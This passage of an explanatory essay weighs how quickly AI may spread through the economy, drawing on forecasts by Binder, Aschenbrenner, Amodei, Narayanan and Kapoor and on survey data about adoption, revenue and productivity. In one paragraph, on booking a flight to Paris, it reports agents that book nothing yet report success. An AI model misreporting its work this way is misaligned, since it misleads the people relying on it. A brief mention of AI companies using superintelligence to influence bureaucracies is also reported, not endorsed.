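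In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimates how fast such an explosion would be. He assumes an AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots, since some remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Robot bodies need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

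In its simplest form, the growth rate of such an economy is

share of net output reinvested × yearly net output ÷ value of the machines that produce it

Suppose machines worth $100 produce $83 of new goods a year, after subtracting the materials used and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If the economy reinvests all of this output, it grows at a continuous rate of 83% a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.83 years, or about ten months. If it reinvests half and consumes the rest, it doubles in about twenty months.

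Binder made the full calculation for 402 industries. He used American government tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from the others and the equipment and buildings it owns. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together without any of them running short of another's products. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction times. It would take closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels. These rates require no new inventions. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about this work, gives the same headline result of a doubling about every year, even under heavy regulation.

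The economy could not grow at that rate when the AI first arrived, because hardly any of the robots would exist yet. Binder modelled the transition separately and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Meanwhile, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machine tools and construction workers, and factories might hire more people.

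Evidence from current manufacturing suggests a slower start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb, would be the parts in shortest supply. If all the suitable reducers now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

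Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. Ten million robots working around the clock would match the hours of about 42 million full-time workers, roughly a quarter of the American labour force. Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. They also looked at how fast factories have responded to sudden demand in the past. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But even with wartime powers and money, the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

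Binder argues that production could still grow a great deal if some tasks required people. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. How far such tasks would hold back a whole economy is a separate dispute. Binder also argues that a ban on the robots would be hard to sustain, because another government would allow them and grow rich. This argument applies better to factories, which can often move to wherever the rules are lightest, than to Waymo, because California's order covers rides on Californian freeways whatever other states allow.

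His reply on diffusion matters most for speed. Nobody knows whether the AI he describes will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" beside that uncertainty. But those years are a large part of the answer if we time the change from the day the AI arrives. If firms took five years to start ordering robots in quantity and the power supply then took four more to double, that first doubling would come nine years after the AI arrived.

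## Would AI workers avoid the usual delays?

Firms might take years to start ordering robots, but an AI that works at a computer would need no new building and perhaps no new procedures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI developers to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a computer-based job as a new hire would, without the firm redesigning the work. It would join video calls, message colleagues, use the firm's ordinary software and work alone on a project for weeks.

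If such an AI existed, electrification would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread, because firms wouldn't have to rebuild their workplaces to use it, as factories built around steam power did for electricity. Millions of office jobs are already designed for someone who reads documents, types and talks, and many firms learned to manage remote staff during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### A worker that fits the existing job

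Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, to a bright employee five minutes into the first day. The model was capable enough for much of the work but lacked the context an employee gets from reading company documents and talking to the team. A new employee is usually useful after a month, so he thought developers could get much more out of models by giving them similar context. Models also had to learn to use a computer as people do and to keep working on one problem for weeks. Developers have since built agents that do some of this, but none of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 test matched the standard of an employee's work.

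Aschenbrenner thinks AI's economic effect could come suddenly even if models improve steadily. A model that falls short of a drop-in worker takes a lot of tedious work to use well, because the firm has to change its procedures and build software around it. If models improve faster than firms can do that work, the drop-in worker will arrive before firms have got much out of earlier models, and the value of AI to the economy will jump, which he calls a "sonic boom" effect.

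Firms that expect drop-in AI workers have a further reason to delay adopting current models. Suppose an insurer could spend $3 million and a year fitting a current model into its claims department, and would then save $1 million a year. If a drop-in worker made the system obsolete three years from now, the insurer would have saved only $2 million and would be $1 million worse off than if it had waited. If the drop-in worker were ten years away, the same project would save $9 million, and waiting would be a mistake. Low use today could therefore be followed by a jump, but it is equally consistent with AI that isn't yet worth much, and usage figures alone can't show which is true.

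Aschenbrenner applies the argument only to jobs that people could do remotely. He accepts that robotics might take longer and that regulation or social choices could easily slow AI's introduction in medicine and law.

### Is diffusion an excuse?

In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel called diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse that people offer when a model can't do a job. He compared adopting an AI with hiring a person. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is risky. They can't be sure what a candidate is like, and the candidates who most want to move may be the ones other employers want to lose. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. A firm that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next thousand. If AI were as capable as people, firms should find adopting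 it easier than hiring. They still hire people, so Patel concludes that the models lack something, most likely the ability to learn on the job.

Amodei answered that diffusion is real and isn't just another name for the models' weaknesses. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a programmer can set up very easily. He said startups adopt such a product many months before a large food company does, although Anthropic offers both the same model. At the large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Someone has to convince executives who don't follow AI that it is worth, say, $50 million. The executives then have to explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how to introduce the product to 3,000 developers. Staff then have to change permissions so that the agent can reach the systems it needs.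 They also have to replace old software that gets in its way, and although the agent can write the replacement, someone has to tell it to do so.

He therefore expects AI capabilities to rise steeply, and their use in the economy to rise steeply slightly later. Adoption would be much faster than for any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He guessed that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that. He thought the revenue could lag by as much as five years, but doubted it would take that long.

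Amodei was buying less computing than he would have if he expected customers to arrive as soon as the models did. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. He said that if it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

The gap between the startup and the food company is good evidence for Amodei's view, because a difference in ability can't explain why two firms adopt the same model at different times. But the gap is only months rather than decades, and it doesn't explain why the startups still employ people. Amodei largely agreed with Patel on that point. He did not think AI was already as capable as people, and he said unreliable computer use was one of the things blocking deployment. Patel also asked why there hadn't been a flood of new software if coding agents were so useful. A programmer working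 alone has no legal department to satisfy, so disappointing results there would suggest a problem with the models rather than with procurement.

Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out the support employers have when they take on strangers. They have employment contracts, references, professional licences and courts that know whom to hold responsible, whereas an AI comes with its supplier's terms of service. Because copies of a model share its errors, a careful firm would check an AI more thoroughly than a new clerk. It could do this once per model instead of once per worker, but it would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model.

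### Limits at every step

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they identify a limit on the speed of each step from invention to diffusion. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Developers then face what the two call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between a model that can do a task and a product that does it every time. If an agent's work takes 50 steps a day and it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish only 61% of days without an error (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. A product also needs more than a model. Social media companies use increasingly general models to choose what to show people, but the rest of such a system can take around a million lines of code.

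Users have to change their habits too. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which can be instant, from diffusion. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Habit had been an obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but OpenAI removed much of it for everyone at once by changing the product.

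Organisations and laws are harder to change from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Better software has been available for decades, but the obstacle is getting the institutions involved to replace a system that has to keep working every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Users had reason to be cautious. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

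The AI Futures Project disputes this evidence in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful ones. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis model, but its doctors can open a chatbot on their phones. The Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Even if the 76% figure is closer to the truth, a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision and can still be sued for it, so doctors' rapid use of AI assistants is weak evidence that the profession would accept AI replacements.

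### Learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from practice, as Waymo's cars did. Much of what organisations know is unwritten or private, so developers may have to repeat this slow process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, such as the effects of a new drug or an untried economic policy. To get it, an AI would need experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reason.

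The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving took two decades because current AI needs so many examples, and that a model that learned as efficiently as a person would avoid most of the delay. That is a reasonable answer for driving skill and much office work, but faster learning wouldn't shorten a drug trial, and a skilled driver still needs permission to drive. Examiners and insurers accept teenagers after a short test because they have a century of experience with teenage drivers.

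Radiology is a good test of both arguments. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He knows of no identified advantage in ability over AI that would explain this, and suggests that a job may involve more than its listed tasks. If so, an AI could pass a test of all of them and still leave part of the job undone, as automatic switches did when they replaced telephone operators. But hospitals were buying tools that read images, not a worker who could also question a surgeon about a patient and follow up a strange result. Radiology therefore supports Narayanan's argument about tools more than it weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about drop-in workers.

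### Hanson's argument from earlier technologies

Robin Hanson reaches a similar forecast without examining AI closely. His Overcoming Bias blog post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, in which "GPT" means general-purpose technology, argues that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to deliver their benefits because their users had to reorganise, and he expects AI to take decades too. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts claimed that the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete, and the economists who disagreed were basically right. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he gullibly believed the hype of that period's AI boom. He follows the technical details less closely now and thinks he doesn't need them.

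The business researcher Andrew McAfee accepts this history but expects generative AI to be faster, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes much more than that, and many firms have found it hard. He would look for noticeable changes in economic growth and in the share of people who work as signs that the big impact has come.

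Hanson's method has the advantage of not relying on anyone's forecast of what models will be able to do. He attributes the earlier delays to the need to reorganise, but his method is weakest on the disputed question of whether a drop-in worker would need much reorganisation, because the answer depends on the technical details he sets aside. Past adoption lags also varied so widely that, although they give reason to expect a delay, they don't show how long it will be.

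### Common ground, and a restatement in 2026

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The statement grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best people. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the AI and build new procedures around it. They also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

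Narayanan and Kapoor concede less here than they seem to, because they regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings and don't think a laboratory could finish one and then release it. The AI would have to gain its last abilities through use in the real world. Each round of development would therefore have to wait for a round of adoption, and a finished drop-in worker could not appear while firms were still learning to use its predecessors. *AI 2027* argues that a laboratory could finish one before release, mainly by automating its own research. If so, the worker could appear before firms had caught up, as Aschenbrenner expects.

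Both sides also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They explained that a system can do well on average and still fail in ways a travel agent never would, such as getting distracted, booking nothing and reporting success. Such failures matter for a drop-in worker because a manager who has to check everything it does will save little time.

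A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues kept the central claim that people and organisations set the pace, but their research priorities had changed. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had written little about self-improving AI because outside obstacles would remain, although they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if it was achieved. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now the first item on the research agenda of STABL, the non-profit that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are founding.

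They also now describe bottlenecks as only the "starting point" of analysis. They agree that clinical trials, not drug discovery, will limit new medicines, but they think anyone who says this should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. They criticise both people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to sweep them aside. If governments and firms can shorten delays on purpose, the timing of earlier technologies is only a rough guide to the timing of AI.

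### Seven delays compared

The disagreement narrows when we consider each historical delay separately. The table distinguishes AI tools that firms can buy now from a drop-in remote worker, which doesn't yet exist.

| Delay | Earlier example | Digital property that helps | With current AI tools | With a drop-in remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Farmers learning about hybrid corn | Instant delivery to devices people already own | Mostly removed, though users must still find out what it is good for | Removed |
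| Price | Steam power before high-pressure engines | Copying, which spreads the cost of training | Shortened | Shortened, if there are enough chips |
| Fixed cost | A reaper on a small farm | Copying, which lets firms rent AI by the task | Removed for the AI, but not for fitting it into the firm | Mostly removed |
| Skills | Engineers learning to design electric factories | Stored knowledge, and use through ordinary language | Shortened | Mostly removed, but managers must learn to delegate and check |
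| Reorganisation | New layouts for electric factories | Copying of procedures, but only between firms run by software | Left | Shortened |
| Local knowledge | The unlisted work of telephone operators | Exact recall of files, and notes shared between copies | Shortened where records exist | Shortened further, if it can learn on the job |
| Law and liability | Approval of modified crops | None | Left | Left, and perhaps lengthened by errors that copies share |

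Lack of awareness, high prices and fixed costs slowed the adoption of many earlier machines, and AI has its clearest advantage in these three areas. Anthropic (2025) says AI has been adopted quickly partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. A one-person business can rent the same model as a bank, for as little as a minute at a time.

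Connecting AI to a firm's own systems has a fixed cost, so firm size still affects whether adoption is worthwhile, though less than farm size did for the reaper. If the connection costs $100,000 and the AI then saves $2,000 a year per employee, a firm with 50 employees recovers the money in one year, while a firm with five needs ten years. A drop-in AI worker that learned the firm's systems as a new employee does would avoid most of this cost.

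Studies of current AI find that firms still need time to build skills and reorganise work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that generative AI has had smaller effects in surveys and official data than in experiments. It suggests that labour markets adjust slowly, and that training needs and company policies delay or restrict use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines firms' use of ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is "only the beginning of deployment", because firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work. Both studies concern tools that assist employees, so they support the table's column on current AI but can't show how firms would treat an AI worker that needed much less help.

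When delays follow one another, the longest remaining delay matters most. A technology might take ten years to reach wide use in an industry: one year for awareness, two for prices to fall, two for skills, three for reorganisation and two for legal approval. An AI tool that removes the awareness and price delays and halves the skills delay would still take six years. A drop-in worker that also removes the rest of the skills delay and cuts reorganisation to six months would take two and a half years, two of them for legal approval. Making the AI cleverer would then save at most another six months, unless it also changed how regulators worked.

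According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, people who expect fast diffusion argue that highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of their own deployment. An AI could draft a security review, rewrite old software and answer a regulator's questions overnight, which would shorten the work within each step. It would do less to shorten the waits between steps, such as the month before a committee next meets, and a person who can be held responsible would still have to accept the risk.

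### Replacing slow firms instead of waiting for them

An economy doesn't have to wait for its slowest firms to reorganise if faster ones can take their customers. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that believers in rapid change could point to nimble startups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. These could adopt AI first and out-compete cautious rivals. Electrification is a partial precedent, since new industries adopted electric power sooner than old ones. A firm founded around AI workers would have no old procedures to replace, and could copy its methods into every new branch.

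Such a firm could also sell finished work. A company that would need a year to bring AI into its accounts department could instead send its accounts to an AI-run bookkeeping firm, as many companies already do with outside bookkeepers. The customer would change suppliers without redesigning much of its own work.

Even very fast entrants would need time to take over an industry. If their combined sales start at 0.1% of a market of constant size and multiply by *g* each year, they reach half of it after

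ln 500 ÷ ln *g* years

A firm's sales take about nine years to grow 500-fold if they double annually, 5.7 years if they triple and 2.7 years if they grow tenfold. An AI-run firm could add workers at any of these rates if it could get the chips. Finding customers would be harder, because many are tied to existing suppliers by contracts or by the trouble of moving their records, and established firms hold private data that a newcomer can't copy.

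Law and liability limit this route most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to restrain even eager adopters, through existing law, new regulation, consumers' preferences and companies' fear of lawsuits and a public backlash. A new bank or clinic needs the same licences as an old one, however it is staffed. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human. One person could direct a firm with ten thousand AI workers, so that rule alone would hardly slow anyone down, but the director would be answerable for all the workers' mistakes.

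Uber also had an easier start than most entrants could expect. Passengers could tell within minutes whether a ride had gone well, and regulators were reluctant to ban a service that voters already liked. A client of an AI-run tax adviser might not discover a mistake until an audit three years later. Insurers would have no long record of such firms to base premiums on, and many clients won't hire an uninsured adviser.

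More radically, the AI Futures Project says that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could have so much influence. They predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But many rules outlive their usefulness, and an AI would not need exceptional persuasive skill to make a good case for changing one, though it would still have to wait for officials or a legislature to act.

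New firms could speed up adoption even without winning many customers, because established firms may move faster once they fear losing business. Amodei says some large companies already take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code sooner. Banks, hospitals and law firms have less to fear from newcomers, because the licences that protect their customers also limit competition.

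## How fast generative AI has spread since 2022

Generative AI spread very quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it, at work or elsewhere. But workers used it in only about 6% of working hours, and economists could barely detect its effect on productivity or employment.

### Users

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, equal to about one in seven people worldwide. Its growth slowed sharply to about 50% in the latest year. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two companies' totals overlap because many people use both, and Gemini's includes people who open the app only once a month.

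Company totals show little about who the users are. The best American record is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey company recruits about 5,000 working-age adults online each time, and the researchers weight the answers to match the government's labour survey. Online volunteers might be unusually keen on technology, but the estimates for ChatGPT agree with those of a survey that recruited people by postal address. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

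The same economists compared generative AI with personal computers and the internet at the same age, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, 55% of Americans surveyed used generative AI (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). About 20% used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC launched, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

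AI's lead over the PC was smaller at work. In 2024, the economists found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces only about as fast as the PC had. By November 2025, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, while a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984. The 1984 figure includes people at terminals connected to large office computers, so the share using PCs was lower.

Generative AI also had a much easier start. An IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, before the buyer added a screen, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for nothing. And many people who have adopted it use it lightly. Nearly 90% of users turn to it every week but only a quarter every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

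In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI has so far given ordinary people few tangible new goods, while earlier industrial revolutions gave them cheaper clothes, sewing machines and plumbing. When he took a few weeks off for his wedding in 2026, he used AI only for searching and for creative work such as the seating chart. He thinks AI is in the first five years of a diffusion that will take about 50 years.

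### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates generative AI use from data that its software collects, adjusted for the devices and internet access in each country. It estimated that about 16% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 64% of working-age people, followed by Singapore with 61%. The United States came 24th with 28%, about half the share in the American survey. The methods differ so much that Microsoft's figures are more useful for ranking countries than for measuring how many people use AI in any one of them.

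Anthropic's 2025 report on the use of its Claude models found wider gaps. Relative to its working-age population, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, Canada 2.9 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Residents of some countries may prefer other AI products, but the gaps fit Comin and Mestieri's finding that recent technologies reach poorer countries quickly but are used much less there.

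### Widespread but shallow

In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. To find out which tasks they used it for, Bick and colleagues looked up the ten most important tasks of each worker's occupation in a government database. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used AI.

Bick and colleagues describe workers' use of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers using it was at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks, but at least half in only about 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of tasks (St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). By occupation, use ranged from 87% of computer research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. The highest rate for any task was only 61%, for reading documents for technical information.

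Workers doing the same task often differed in whether they used AI for it. The task explained only 11% of the variation in use. Allowing for differences between individual workers as well raised this to 44%, but age, sex, race and education accounted for very little of the increase. As with the startups and large companies that Amodei described, the models' abilities alone can't explain these differences, because nearly everyone can get the same models.

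Bick and colleagues suspect that part of the explanation is learning. Workers who had been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users. The early users may have been keener to begin with, so the researchers also compared workers by how many people used AI for the kinds of tasks that made up the rest of their work. A 10-point rise in AI use for a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points for the remaining task. If learning carries over from one task to another, workers will use AI for more tasks even if models don't improve.

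Rules and working conditions probably matter too. Based on earlier estimates of what language models could help with, 54% of receptionists would have been expected to use AI, but only 8% did. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers often handle confidential data, follow fixed procedures and have little incentive to experiment. Their results for individual occupations can be unreliable, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. For example, they found that 61% of construction equipment operators used generative AI at work, three times the predicted share.

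### Six per cent of working hours

The share of all American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The researchers ask people how many days they used it and roughly how long each day, then take the midpoint of the range the answers allow. They changed the time categories after August 2024, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.5% to 3.5% that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

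The FRED Blog credits the increase both to new users and to heavier use by existing ones. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers who had used AI in the previous week suggests that new users account for nearly all of it:

late 2024: 4.1% ÷ 26.3% = 15.6% of a user's hours

spring 2026: 6.3% ÷ 39.2% = 16.1% of a user's hours

If AI users work the same hours as everyone else, the average user spent a little over six hours of a 40-hour week using AI at both dates. Experienced users may have increased their hours while new, lighter users pulled the average down.

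These hours are also a poor measure of how much people use agents. A programmer might spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then attend meetings while it works for four hours. The survey could record either figure, depending on how the programmer answers.

Workers also estimate how much longer their work would have taken without AI. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the estimated savings rose from 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to the growth of output per hour. That figure is probably too high, because people may overestimate the savings and may spend some of the saved time on breaks.

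### Do 18% of firms use AI, or 78%?

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, contacting some 200,000 every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which would include drafting emails, and the share rose to 17–18%.

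On the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of Census Bureau results, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

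Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census results with two of these surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adds a version of the Census results weighted by employment. All four figures are from around the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
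| Census Bureau | Someone at each business | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Someone at each business | Workers whose firms use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firms use AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the difference comes from what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees, which use AI more, make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. A survey that gives every firm equal weight therefore mostly measures AI use at small businesses.

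But weighting explains less than Allen suggests. When the Census researchers weighted their data by employment, the figure rose only from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives', and most of the rest must come from how people understood the question and who answered it. The Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and respondents may still leave out minor uses. An executive may count a small trial, or may feel pressure to report that the firm is keeping up. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI.

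The Census data also seem to undercount AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms whose workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers say they use generative AI themselves. Both figures can be exactly right only if every worker at those firms uses it. Either the people answering for firms don't know about some of their colleagues' use, or workers overstate their own.

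Firms that use AI often use it narrowly. The Census researchers found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

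Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In the six surveys to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. The smallest firms were slightly more likely to use it than firms with five to nineteen employees. Size alone explains part of the large firms' lead, because a firm with a thousand employees is more likely to have at least one team that uses AI.

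### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of work hours that involves AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Amodei said in his interview with Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. Li and Bye project that AI companies' revenue will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. They assume fivefold growth each year, which implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026.

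Business customers account for much of the growth. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated that companies' spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025, according to HatchWorks, a software firm. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI model developers now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

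Revenue can grow this fast while use stays shallow if a few customers spend heavily. A coding agent that runs for hours generates far more text than a chatbot helping an office worker with a letter, and the customer pays for all of it. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields such as software engineering might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Even $200 billion a year in revenue would be only about 0.4% of wages worldwide.

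### Productivity

So far, AI has raised American output mainly through investment in data centres and their equipment and software. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that this investment contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, although imported computers offset much of that contribution in some quarters. Carollo and colleagues add that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to increase overall inflation.

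American productivity has grown faster since late 2022 than it did before the pandemic, but most Federal Reserve economists who have studied the change attribute little of it to AI. Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, but that a small group of industries produced most of the overall gain and differences in AI use explained little of it.

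Soto and colleagues compared sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed sectors, such as finance and information, but it already was before ChatGPT. They would consider it better evidence of AI's effect if the gap between more and less exposed sectors widened. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic. He had expected AI's effect to appear soon in the national productivity figures, and after a large upward revision in early 2026 he concluded that it was beginning to appear.

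Economists may find so little because the workers' own estimates imply a gain of at most half a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect in figures that vary by more than that for other reasons. Firms may also fail to turn faster work into more output. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, saving 15% of the week. If the finished code then waits for the same two reviewers, the firm releases no more software than before. Spending on new procedures could also be holding down measured productivity for now, as in the J-curve.

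In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed.

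### Jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and almost all the other firms reported no change. Tabarrok presents these results under the headline "So Far, So Good". But the survey gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much.

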